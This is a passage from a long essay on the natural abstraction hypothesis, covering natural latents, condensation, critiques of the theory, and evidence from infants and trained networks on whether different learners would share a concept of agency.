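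Translating one learner's latent into the other's may be impractical. In the probabilistic version, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but the function might be a huge table with no pattern in it. In the 2024 version, a short program does the translation, but it may take impossibly long to run. Chan and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling rule that is easy to apply and practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stores the scrambled form of Alice's 200 bits, the two latents contain the same information, and a short program can recover Alice's by scrambling one candidate after another until the result matches, but that could take 2^200 attempts. Wentworth agreed in 2023 that the theory left out how learners represent their abstractions and said he was working on it, but the 2025 theorems still deal only with information.

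If the concept of an agent takes 300 bits, as some supporters hope, it is probably too short for the 2024 theorem to guarantee that two learners share it. The theorem's bound contains a constant factor and a logarithmic term, and it assumes that both learners use the same reference machine. If they don't, the errors must also include the length of an interpreter, which could be hundreds of bits on Kolmogorov's rough estimate. Two latents of 200 bits can never be more than about 200 bits apart, so a bound of several hundred bits would allow them to have nothing in common. The theorem is more informative for long latents in rich data.

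### What the learners have to agree on first

Alice and Bob need to make the same predictions only about the observations in question. This is a reasonable idealisation for learners with plenty of data about the same things. Bob's latent must also account for all the dependence between those observations. If he has noticed only some of it, his latent has a mediation error, and the bound loosens accordingly.

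The assumption that both learners divide the world into the same observations is more demanding. Chan and colleagues give the example of two particles that are either both on the right or both on the left. Suppose both are near +10 or both near −10, with a small, independent, bell-shaped wobble in each position. The side can be inferred from either position alone, so it is a natural latent. A physicist could equally well describe the same system by the particles' centre of mass and the signed distance between them. The centre of mass reveals the side, but the distance depends only on the wobbles and gives no information about the side. In this description the two variables are independent, so there is no redundant information.

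Wentworth replies that physics is local, which provides a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. Using variables that mix distant patches of space makes no sense, and a learner's senses won't normally deliver such mixtures. Changing the description within a single patch doesn't affect what that patch has in common with others. Chan and colleagues are not convinced, because physicists describe large numbers of particles by a centre of mass and distances from it, which seems a perfectly reasonable choice. Many small local changes of description on overlapping patches can also add up to one that mixes everything.

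Locality seems to me a good reply for gases, gears and other things spread out in space, where neighbouring patches are an obvious place to start. It helps less with companies, promises or computer programs, whose parts need not be near each other. Either way, the theorems take the choice of observations as given. They show that learners who share a frame will share certain concepts within it, but supporters of a short definition of agency also need a reason to expect learners to share a frame.

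Even with the same frame, the learners may not share individual concepts. The theorems treat everything the observations have in common as a single latent, and determine it only up to a change of notation. If patches of a gear reveal both its speed and its temperature, the natural latent is the pair. One learner could store speed and temperature, and another their sum and difference. Each can compute the other's pair, so both have found the natural latent, but the second learner has no separate concept of temperature. Chan and colleagues noted that none of the results showed that abstractions are distinct items, and the two theorems of 2025 don't address this either.

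### When there is no natural latent

Many sets of observations have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some quantity is certain to have the same value in every observation, and the observations are otherwise independent. Three flips of a coin of unknown bias have none, because the flips are related only through the bias, and one flip reveals very little about it.

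Information shared by only some of the observations can prevent a natural latent from existing. Suppose the first two of the four strings share another 100 bits, taken from their private parts. The shortest joint description is now 3,300 bits. A latent with only the 200 bits common to all four gives 3,400. Adding the extra 100 bits to the latent brings the joint description back to 3,300, but the third and fourth strings then take 100 more bits to describe, so no latent satisfies both conditions. Trees pose the same problem, because two firs have much in common that a fir and an acacia don't. One proposed remedy is a hierarchy, with a latent for each kind of tree and another latent over those.

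A worse case is information that no single observation contains. Let two strings be random, and let a third have a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Any two of the strings are independent, so nothing is redundant, yet any two determine the third. Ordinary objects have some information of this kind. You can't tell from the state of one atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, but you can from the states of all the atoms together. Choosing larger chunks often helps, since a dog's ear or a fragment of its DNA is informative on its own. A weaker condition, that the latent must be recoverable from all the observations but one, is too permissive. Wentworth has described finding the right condition between these two as an open problem. The problem matters for agency because agency may depend more on how a system's parts work together than on anything each part reveals.

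### How far the theorems support the hypothesis

Wentworth once said it was "basically proven" that the summaries relevant at a distance are much smaller than the systems they summarise. Chan and colleagues replied that no theorem dealt with the size of the summaries, and he agreed that he had overstated his claim. He had also hoped to show that once we know the summary, what remains has a standard and manageable statistical form. That proof failed, and he told Chan and colleagues that the statement had an 80 per cent chance of being false.

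Another critic in 2023 shared Wentworth's hope and had pursued it independently, but thought his theorems didn't support his claims. One theorem needed infinitely many variables, so it didn't apply to windows, since there are only finitely many of them. Another assumed that a small summary of the data existed, but the question was why such summaries exist so often. The critic also guessed that a definition loose enough to cover windows would admit very many natural abstractions, and that which ones a mind pays attention to would depend heavily on its design, training and goals.

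The 2025 theorems largely resolve the complaint about infinity, since they hold for two observations and have explicit error terms. They don't answer the question about summaries, because they also assume that a natural latent exists. The guess about too many abstractions remains plausible, because each way of choosing observations can have its own natural latent and the theorems don't rank the choices.

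A reviewer of the 2024 version found the mathematics interesting but said it lacked a rigorous example of a latent that satisfies the conditions. The reviewer suggested constructing one by running a complicated program on several long random inputs and treating the program as the latent of its outputs. This works only if each output reveals the program, as each of the four strings reveals the shared 200 bits. For example, a program might contain a long secret text, print it if the input begins with 500 zeros, and otherwise return the input unchanged. This program is complicated, but random inputs will almost never trigger the text, so the outputs have nothing in common and the program isn't their latent.

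The same reviewer argued that categories also depend on values. Learners care more about features that matter for their decisions, and this affects which categories are worth having. Someone allergic to nuts has reason to sort desserts by whether they contain nuts, a distinction other people can ignore. The usual reply is that most goals require much the same information, since little other information survives at a distance. A mouse that wanted to befriend the cat would still need to know where the cat was. This reply works well for positions and temperatures, but it is weaker for categories that group things by their consequences for a particular creature, such as "poisonous" or "edible", because a learner with a different body would draw the line elsewhere.

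### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends natural latents to cases where different groups of observations have different things in common. In *Condensation*, Abram Demski (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to keep the pile as small as possible, whatever the visitor asks. Differential equations help with questions about both fluid mechanics and population growth, so they should have their own notebook with both tags. Copying them into a separate notebook for each subject would make the pile larger for a visitor who asks about both.

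In the mathematical version, the questions are variables and the notebooks are latents. The score for a set of questions is the total entropy of the latents the clerk has to fetch, counting for each latent only the entropy it adds to the more widely tagged latents above it. The score can't be lower than the entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions.

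When the first two of the four strings share an extra 100 bits, the strings have no natural latent, but they do have a perfect condensation. One notebook holds the 200 bits common to all four, another holds the 100 bits common to the first two, and each string has its own notebook for the remainder (700 bits for each of the first two and 800 for each of the others). Retrieving string 1 takes 200 + 100 + 700 = 1,000 bits. Strings 1 and 2 together take 1,700, strings 1 and 3 take 1,800, and all four take 3,300. Each total is the length of the shortest description of the strings requested.

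Ordinary compression doesn't lead to such a tidy arrangement, since we may have to unpack the shortest description of a set of data in full before we can use it to answer any question. In a follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski calls the missing property local relevance, meaning that a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question. *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) gives an example with 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. A network that turns one block of random numbers into all 36 points scores well only on questions about all of them at once. A model with separate variables for the position of each cluster, the position of each group and the shape of the clusters scores well on most sets of points. Its score isn't perfect, because a few points don't locate the centre of a cluster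 exactly.

Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables must correspond. If we bundle any latent with all those above it, one learner's bundle determines the other's. A version with error terms covers nearly perfect condensations. *A Summary of Condensation* shows that the agreement between two natural latents is the special case in which only one latent is shared. The more general theorem brings the mathematics closer to individual concepts because it separates what all the observations share from what only some of them share. It still can't separate a gear's speed from its temperature if the same patches reveal both.

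Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. The three strings of which any two determine the third are a counterexample. If each has 1,000 bits, a perfect score on every single string and every pair requires three separate notebooks of 1,000 bits, but then answering a request for all three means retrieving 3,000 bits when 2,000 would be enough. Demski adds that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed, and that the rule for fetching notebooks is artificial. If the clerk could choose freely which notebooks to fetch, the best arrangement would be a separate compressed answer to every question, with no shared concepts. He thinks counting storage as well as retrieval in the score might bring shared concepts back.

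According to Demski, Eisenstat aims to explain agreement between agents without assuming one correct way to represent the world. The mathematics doesn't fully reflect that aim, because it gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct, apart from notation. But those latents are correct only relative to the variables the learner starts with, which Demski suggests thinking of as the questions that interest the learner. A learner's values can therefore enter the theory through its list of questions, and the comparison theorem applies only to learners with the same list.

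## Is agency a concept that different learners would share?

A natural latent is defined relative to a list of observations, so what two learners share depends on what is on the list. For agency, the observations could be many actions of one system, or many systems such as animals, firms and programs.

### Many runs of one robot

Suppose two learners watch the robot that heads for one cell on a 10 by 10 grid and stops there. It starts each run from a random cell, and each complete run counts as one observation. Either learner can tell the goal from any single run, because the robot stops there, so the goal is redundant. If the robot chooses at random between equally short routes, the runs are independent given the goal, so the goal also mediates. It is therefore a natural latent, and each learner's version of it determines the other's. Single moves would work badly as observations, because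 a step to the right from near the middle of the grid only reduces the uncertainty about the goal from 6.6 bits to about 5.6.

But the learners share only the destination of one robot. A ball released from random points in a valley also always comes to rest at the same spot, which is a natural latent for the same reasons. A learner could store a separate fact of this kind for the robot, the ball and every river without ever sorting them into agents and non-agents.

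### Many kinds of agent

Suppose instead that each observation is everything a learner knows about a large group of systems, with one group each for animals, firms and programs. No particular goal is redundant across the groups, because a fox and a bank have different goals. But the way goals, circumstances and actions fit together may recur. Systems of all three kinds get around obstacles, gather resources that are useful for many purposes, and change course when their situation changes. A learner who knew this about animals could predict some of it for firms.

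Most facts about each group would remain unexplained, such as how a squirrel finds its nuts or how a bank sets its interest rates. Mediation still holds as long as these facts are unrelated across groups. But firms consist of people and people write programs, so the groups have much in common besides the pursuit of goals, and a single latent is unlikely to satisfy both conditions. Condensation suits this case better because it has separate notebooks for what different sets of observations share. The question is then how much the notebook for all three groups would contain. It might hold detailed principles of planning, or little more than the fact that these systems tend to get certain results.

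### Why agents keep turning up

A learner has more reason to form a concept if the things it covers are common and predicting them is useful. Agents on Earth seem to meet both conditions. Natural selection has favoured animals that seek food and avoid predators in many separate lineages, competition removes firms that ignore their costs, and engineers train programs to reach targets. Predicting agents is also useful to other animals. A rabbit, for example, has an advantage if it can tell where a fox is heading as well as where it is.

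Wentworth suspects that such different systems also have a common structure. In Daniel Filan's interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he describes the two cases that drew him to the subject. The first is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar although it is so small that it can measure the concentration only very roughly. It keeps a chemical record of recent sugar levels. While they rise, it keeps swimming, and when they fall, it stops, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction. This is enough to bring a whole tray of bacteria to a sugar cube. Biologists say that the cell gathers information and makes decisions, but they model it with systems of equations and have no way to extract a goal or a world model from them.

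The second case is financial markets. Making money from a market without taking risks is very hard, and some well-known theorems seem to imply that any system nobody can exploit acts as if it were maximising a single utility function. Wentworth tried to find the market's utility function and learned that in general it has none. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will then trade one for the other depends on which traders grew rich in the meantime.

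For example, suppose one trader always keeps four fifths of her wealth in Apple and one fifth in Google, and another does the reverse. If they are equally rich, the shares trade one for one. If the first trader owns seven ninths of the wealth, one Apple share trades for two Google shares, even though the market's total holdings are the same. A single utility function over those holdings would have to give the same exchange rate in both cases.

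Wentworth takes the failure to mean that the theory of ideal agents needs repair, since the market still looks like an agent. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which recasts a debate he had with Yudkowsky, opens with his complaint that alignment researchers don't understand the most basic theory of agents. He thinks "agency" refers to a cluster of concepts, including goals, optimisation and world models, which researchers will have to work out together, as Newton did with force, mass and acceleration. He argues that if people can understand cells and markets intuitively in these terms, a mathematical account must exist.

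Biologists, economists and engineers all talk about goals, but this is weaker evidence than it appears that different learners would share the concept of agency. They are all human, and may be applying one habit, learned from dealing with people, to everything else. *Social agency* offers a reason why the habit works so well on people. Over thousands of years, people copied those who succeeded, and behaviour directed at goals tended to succeed, so culture selected behaviour that is easy to describe by its goals. Bacteria have no such history, but someone who assumes that they want sugar will correctly predict that they gather round the sugar cube, so the habit captures something real about them too.

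### A thousand games

Thane Ruthenis argues in *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* (2022) that any learner facing enough variety will arrive at a general notion of pursuing a goal. He imagines a program that must play 1,000 games with different rules. It could store a separate set of tricks for each game, plus cues for when to use which, but this would take a lot of memory. The only thing these sets have in common is that they win, so an abstraction that keeps only what they share would be "something that wins given a ruleset". Ruthenis identifies this with an optimiser that chooses actions because they lead to good results.

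He thinks the real world resembles the thousand games. Chemistry, psychology and geopolitics all follow from physics, but molecules, people and states behave so differently that each level needs its own rules. Mathematics has similar layers, since nobody does trigonometry from the axioms of set theory. A learner in such a world doesn't know in advance how many sets of rules it will meet, so it can't prepare tricks for all of them.

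Ruthenis supports this with a toy model from an earlier paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. A training process has P bits of optimisation power to spend on N games. It can spend f(x) of them on building a planner into the program, which then contributes x bits of its own in every game. What is left goes into tuning the program for individual games, so the power available in each game is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

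Suppose P is a million bits, and a planner that contributes 20 bits per game takes 100,000 bits to build. With 1,000 games, tuning alone gives 1,000 bits per game, and building the planner lowers this to 920. With 100,000 games, tuning alone gives 10 bits per game, and building the planner raises this to 29. Building the planner gives more bits per game than tuning alone when there are more than 5,000 games. The paper warns that the model makes many questionable assumptions, including that skill in one game doesn't help in another.

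A commenter objected that generality and efficiency must conflict. To predict the Earth's orbit from a description of every atom in the solar system, an efficient learner would replace the planets with points, but it would then lose nearly all the information it could have used to answer other questions. Ruthenis's learner avoids this by keeping the ability to switch between descriptions, but that ability also takes resources, and he doesn't estimate how much in his argument.

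### Becoming an agent and having the concept

Ruthenis claims that learners under enough pressure become agents, and that they represent the concept of an agent, so that they could apply it to a fox or a firm. These claims need separate support. The thousand games are mainly relevant to the first, because the 1,000 sets of tricks are programs that training might have produced, not things the program observes in its environment. The planner is a better program that training might also have produced. A route-finding program in a car plans ahead but cannot recognise other planners. Conversely, a program that only predicts the movements of animals might represent their goals in detail without pursuing any goals itself.

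Becoming an agent could still make the concept easier to learn. A learner that already contains a planner can predict another agent by running its own planner with a different goal, much as people imagine what they would do in someone else's place. The learner would then already contain most of the code for an agent detector, so K(agent | world model) could be small. This works best for agents whose planning resembles the learner's own, so two learners that planned very differently might recognise different sets of agents.

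### Concepts that serve a purpose

*Abstractions are not Natural* attributes most agreement between learners to similarities between the learners themselves. A learner with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". Someone who has never come across a laptop won't have the concept of one, and a learner with unlimited memory may have no use for concepts at all.

Learners that differ only in their goals can still use different concepts. In the post's example, two programs play a game on a 6-by-6 board of black and white squares, which they can flip one at a time. The first program scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The second scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim"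 and "middle". The post concludes that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds only for learners with similar senses, surroundings, limitations and goals, which brings it close to the trivial claim that identical learners have identical concepts.

Wentworth replied that learners do need similar surroundings to converge, but that the hypothesis would be in doubt if capable learners with different goals or limitations failed to do so. Different senses matter less as learners become more capable, since people developed the concept of infrared light without being able to see it. He expects narrow learners to use different parts of one set of natural concepts, and general learners to be able to learn any of them when needed. Neither program in the board game is general in this sense.

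A commenter suggested putting both programs on the same board. Each would then need the other's concepts to predict its moves. With a single opponent, a program could memorise that this player turns the rim white. With hundreds of opponents who want different patterns, it would help to have a general concept of what a player wants, and to work out each new player's pattern from its first few moves. So the dependence of concepts on goals, which makes different learners less likely to share "rim" and "top half", can make them more likely to share "agent". A learner among many agents with different goals has a reason to represent goals in general, whatever its own goal is. The exceptions are learners that have no other agents around them or do not need to predict any, such as a program that forecasts the weather.

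Another critic argued to Wentworth that the best summary of a system depends on the observer, using the pressure of a gas as an example. Pressure is a good summary for someone who cares about the gas as a whole, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know where a particular molecule is. Wentworth answered that an observer can't choose freely what to track, because collisions soon make the molecule's position impossible for any ordinary observer to predict. He accepted that the best summary therefore depends on what an observer can measure. But he thought that tracking widely useful quantities helps a learner with many goals, much as gathering resources and information helps a player who won't learn the winning conditions until late in a game.

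The critic made the same argument about agency, saying that observers with different senses, goals and computing power will find Dennett's intentional stance useful for different things. A reader replied that this leaves open the interesting question of why the stance works as well as it does. I think the reader is right that the answer must lie largely in the systems described, since a rock won't dodge obstacles whatever the observer needs. But observers might still disagree about which systems count as agents.

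### A summary of other facts

S. J. Beard accepts that agency is one of the most useful concepts people have for prediction, but denies that it marks a fundamental division in the world. Beard compares agency to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. Parfit held that being the same person as before just consists in mental connections between the earlier person and the later one. Talk of identity summarises those connections, and the summary can fail in unusual cases. For Beard, calling a system an agent similarly summarises facts about how it processes information, models itself, maintains its boundary and makes decisions. This summary works for people but may mislead when applied to AI.

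Beard worries in particular that researchers treat one simple model, the utility maximiser, as what real agents are and regard everything else as a flawed copy. Someone might have no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer without regarding the two as exactly equal. Such a person has no single ranking of outcomes, but can avoid exploitation by refusing any exchange that isn't a clear improvement. This resembles Wentworth's market, which has no utility function but can't be exploited. Wentworth takes such cases as clues to a better account of ideal agents, whereas Beard doubts that there is an ideal that agents must approach.

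Several readers thought Beard's target was too narrow. One pointed out that utility maximisation belongs to the theory of rationality and that people can discuss agency without it. The same reader asked what makes a concept natural, arguing that if usefulness in science is enough, agency does as well as many concepts in biology. Beard asked for a clear boundary, or a clear property that comes in degrees, but conceded that our interests also affect which boundaries seem clear. Another reader thought evolution makes agency a natural concept for any creature that moves and senses. He added that a utility function matching one person's real behaviour would have a Kolmogorov complexity at least comparable to the size of the genome. If so, the complexity is in people's goals, and a short definition of agency could still cover them.

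Different learners can share a concept that summarises other facts, as they do with temperature, if those facts tend to occur together. Suppose that half the systems a learner meets are agents, that each of six traits, such as planning, learning and maintaining a boundary, is present in 90 per cent of agents and 10 per cent of other systems, and that the traits are independent once we know whether the system is an agent. Knowing whether one trait is present then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the system is an agent, and knowing this for three traits leaves 0.14. If we treat the six traits as two observations of three traits each, then by the theorem on natural latents any exact mediator between the observations leaves at most 0.28 bits of uncertainty about whether the system is an agent.

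Once we include systems that plan well but never learn, or that talk fluently about their goals but drop them when the conversation ends, the traits no longer go together, and we can predict less from calling something an agent. Evolution may have combined these traits so regularly in animals that one word was enough, but engineers can build them separately. Beard's argument is therefore strongest for artificial systems, which alignment researchers most want the concept to cover.

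### One concept or several

If the traits of agency don't always occur together, several narrower concepts might be more useful than one. *We are confused about agency* compares agency with biological life. All living things are subject to evolution and thermodynamics, and most use DNA, but their mechanisms vary greatly and no short formula covers them. The author expects agency to be similar, and recommends studying specific problems, such as how one system can reliably accept correction from another. In the comments, the author adds that the best current explanation of agency doesn't have "a very short compressed length".

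A reader asked which items on a long list were agents. The author said yes to a nematode worm, an ant swarm, Amazon, a robot arm and a rocket that steers itself. A thermostat was at best a very weak agent, evolution was not one, and it was sometimes useful to describe the United Kingdom as one. The author sees agents as a cluster of systems that tend to learn and to plan how to reach narrow targets, with no natural sharp definition. Most people would probably agree with many of these answers, but they would disagree with each other about the robot arm and the rocket.

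Specialists also classify agents differently. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) counts only some goal-directed systems as agents, and defines a goal-directed system as a small thing moving within a larger field that guides it, with sunflowers as a model case. According to *A phylogeny of agents*, an ant colony can be several kinds of agent at once, depending on which discipline describes it. *Taxonomy of agents* reports that control theorists and developmental biologists make different testable predictions about goal-directed behaviour in living things, so at least some of the disagreement is about facts and not just different ways of describing the same thing.

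Ruffini, Castaldo and an AI agent named Klaus (2026) claim that bacteria, people, companies and language models must share a hidden structure if the word "agent" is more than an empty metaphor. They leave out the possibility that the uses of the word overlap without a feature common to all of them. Bacteria and people both maintain their bodies, people and companies both make plans, and companies and language models both produce documents, but none of these is true of all four.

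People disagree even about whether an agent is separate from its surroundings. One commenter on *We are confused about agency* said that the separation exists only in the observer's model. Another replied that two people exchanging comments online are measurably separate, because far more information flows within each brain than between them. That gives different learners a reason to draw the same boundary around a person. This test is less useful for a company, whose staff may exchange more information with customers than with each other.

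### Convergence that could have gone otherwise

Jan Kulveit (2026), in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, takes a position between these views. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because they all had to move quickly through water. But the shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid and octopuses, which hunt in the same seas without one, look nothing like sharks. Kulveit likewise expects learners under similar pressures in similar surroundings to arrive at similar concepts, though learners built or trained differently may arrive at different ones.

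Computation takes energy everywhere, so any learner gains from treating an apple as one object with a position and a speed instead of tracking some 10^25 separate quantities. Kulveit would expect visiting aliens to know arithmetic and geometry whatever their size. He puts "agents" in a second group, along with tools, containers and obstacles, which he would expect from aliens that live at similar scales to ours and act in similar environments. The third group includes chairs, money and promises, which aliens would need to study the Earth or learn from human data to acquire.

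Some readers couldn't see how this differs from the natural abstraction hypothesis. One complained that Kulveit hadn't explained how a concept that reflects the structure of the world could differ from one that similar learners converge on. The same reader thought the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save time and memory, are practically universal. If learners needed to share more than these, the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting. Wentworth already requires learners to have similar surroundings and general capabilities, so an alien that had never met an agent would not be a counterexample to his hypothesis.

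For agency, the two positions differ mainly over how much the learners need to have in common. A planet-sized mind that takes a century over each thought might try to predict what happens on the Earth's surface. Wentworth would expect it to find the concept of an agent eventually, because the alternative is to simulate the molecules. Under Kulveit's hypothesis, it could manage with different concepts, perhaps ones for whole ecosystems and economies that leave out individual animals and people. Kulveit points out that agreement among similar learners fits both views. *An ontology of representations* argues similarly that current AI systems are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it. Telling the two hypotheses apart would require learners that differ in scale, senses or training.

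The difference matters because learners that share a concept only under certain conditions may stop agreeing when those conditions change. Kulveit gives the example of an image classifier that agrees with people about ordinary photographs but not about photographs altered to mislead it.

### A simple core with human additions

The writers disagree partly because they mean different things by "agent". One reader advised Ruthenis to drop the word and write about optimisers. A natural compromise is that the concept has a simple core, which many learners would find, and many human additions. *Why do we care about agency for alignment* quotes a candidate for the core, on which agency is "one possible shadow of the deep structure of optimization", roughly the ability to work back from outcomes to choices. The table shows what this core would leave out of each sense.

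| Writer | What counts as an agent | What the core leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | A system with goals and a world model, possibly including bacteria and markets | Little, if working back from outcomes requires a model |
| Ruthenis | A learner that can pursue a goal under any rules | The ability to cope with new rules |
| Beard | A goal-directed system that also seeks coherence or plans strategically | The drive towards coherence |
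| *We are confused about agency* | A member of a loose cluster of systems that learn and plan | The learning, and the looseness |

Kulveit uses a further sense when he discusses active inference, a theory from neuroscience. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he explains that the theory describes a mind that predicts its own sensations and acts to make the predictions come true. Someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea but isn't can either revise the expectation or pick up the cup. Kulveit doubts that the theory covers as much as its supporters claim, but he would welcome something like a "physics of agency", so he can prefer messy biological comparisons without rejecting a core.

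If the core took 300 bits and the additions a million, a supporter who called agency simple and a sceptic who called it complex could both be right about the concept each had in mind. A reader of *We are confused about agency* made a comparison with a laptop's operating system. It needs a lot of code for the laptop's particular screen, keyboard and memory, but a few principles still make it much easier to understand than an arbitrary program of the same length.

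The compromise wouldn't settle everything. Wentworth regards ideal agents as a limit that real ones approach, with people closer to it than bacteria and bacteria closer than rocks. Beard could accept the core as one useful description among several, but not as an ideal of that kind. *We are confused about agency* questions whether anyone can say where the core ends. If the core includes the basic rule for updating probabilities, it is hard to see why it should exclude the rest of statistics. And because agents invent theories, a theory of agents keeps expanding to include those theories. A commenter proposed that the core consists of whatever minds converge on and keep when they modify themselves, but nobody can yet test this for those minds.

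The additions to the core would matter a lot to engineers. The core covers people, companies, chess programs and perhaps bacteria. A machine that had only the core could not follow an instruction to defer to its operators, because owners, users and intruders are all agents, and it would also need the human distinctions between them.

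## Evidence from infants and trained networks

Researchers can test some of these predictions on trained networks and infants. Most studies of networks are about whether learners converge on concepts in general. They use images, captions or molecules, and few deal with agents. The infant studies deal with agents, but all infants have human brains and human parents, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence about other kinds of learner.

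### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Much of the later work on networks responds to this proposal.

A network converts each image or sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar items tend to get nearby embeddings. The numbers in two networks have no common meaning, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They used images from Wikipedia with their captions, 1,024 pairs in all. For each pair, they found the ten images nearest to its image in a vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language model, and counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. The score is the average over all pairs i of

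|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of item i in model A. Identical arrangements score 1. Unrelated ones score k/(n − 1) on average for n items, which is about 0.01 here.

Better language models scored higher on similarity to vision models, but the best score was 0.16, so even the most similar pair shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

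"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that the representations in different networks converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, because larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and because networks favour simple fits to their data. The third reason links convergence to short descriptions, but what counts as simple for a network depends on its architecture, much as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine.

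Huh and colleagues also proved convergence for an idealised world of separate events, in which every sensor registers each event without losing information. Suppose a learner's task is to tell whether two observations a and b occurred close together in time. Its best embeddings f satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

The logarithm measures how much more often the two events occur together than they would by chance. If sensors lose no information, this value is the same for all of them, so a learner with a camera and a learner with text arrive at the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors do lose information. For example, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The proof also shares a limitation with the theorems on natural latents. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every similarity unchanged, so two learners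 can agree on all the similarities without storing any concept in the same way.

### How much the models agree

Similarity scores can rise for reasons unrelated to what models have learned. Wider networks look more alike by chance under some measures, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by shuffling the captions, recalculating the scores many times, and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data usually gave. They tested 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model. For a common measure that compares all the similarities between items at once, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For a measure of shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models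 converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall arrangement or the distances.

The score also depends on how many items are searched. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the number of neighbours at ten but searched for them among 15 million images and captions instead of 1,024. The score of their main pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be another vehicle for both models, because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model may find a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared between 35 and 62 per cent of their neighbours, so a large collection doesn't inevitably cause such a drop.

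When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours at one per cent of the collection's size, agreement between images and text stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. Contrary to the 2024 trend, recent language models with better scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge did not match vision models more closely.

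In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued that agreement between models extends beyond neighbours. They linked all the items into a tree with the smallest total length and checked whether two models produced the same links. Better models shared more links, but this trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to match. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied that such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 per cent of those the models shared, so the tree measure mostly repeats the older comparison of neighbours.

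Shi and colleagues also doubt Gröger and colleagues' correction. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop that Shi and colleagues could predict from properties of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the trend kept its direction. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

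*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that there is no consensus on what models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that part of the measured agreement is spurious correlation. The agreement on neighbours survived the shuffling test, so chance alone can't explain it. The best-supported conclusion is that image and text models share coarse categories. These could be enough to separate foxes from rocks, but finer distinctions matter for thermostats and frozen policies, and the proposed definitions of agency disagree about whether those are agents.

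### Translation without examples

The theorems on natural latents guarantee that a translation between two learners exists, but not that anyone can find it. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found translations between models that embed text, without any text for which they had both embeddings. They gave their program a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by another. The program learned to map each set into a common space and out again, under three main constraints:

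1. Translated embeddings must be statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the target model.
2. Translating an embedding there and back must return roughly the original.
3. Translation must preserve the similarities between passages.

To test a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether it was closest to the right passage among 8,192 candidates. Three of their five main models share an underlying architecture, and embeddings from these three matched almost perfectly even without translation. In the other 14 combinations, which are the real test, untranslated embeddings almost never matched, but the translations were right between 82 and 100 per cent of the time.

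Jha and colleagues trained the program on passages from Wikipedia. On medical records, its accuracy was 60 per cent for one pair of models and 1 per cent for another. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts. Even so, their result is stronger evidence of common structure than overlapping neighbours are, at least for models that all learned from text.

These methods compare whole embeddings. Researchers get closer to individual concepts with sparse autoencoders, programs that split a network's activity into many features, each active on only a few inputs. In 2024 Michael Lan and colleagues matched features that were active on the same words in different language models, and found that the matched features were arranged more alike than expected by chance. The comparison leaves out features without a good match, so it can't show that most features are shared.

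### Models that learned from people

An image model and a language model could agree because both reflect the structure of the world, or because both learned from people. People write the captions, choose what to photograph, and usually put one recognisable object in the middle of the frame. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often aim for systems that reason like humans, which could also make the systems alike.

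The problem is worse for agency, because language marks agents in its grammar. A program that predicts text must learn that foxes, banks and governments "decide" and "try" while rocks generally don't. If two language models classify the same things as agents, that may be because both have learned how English speakers use verbs.

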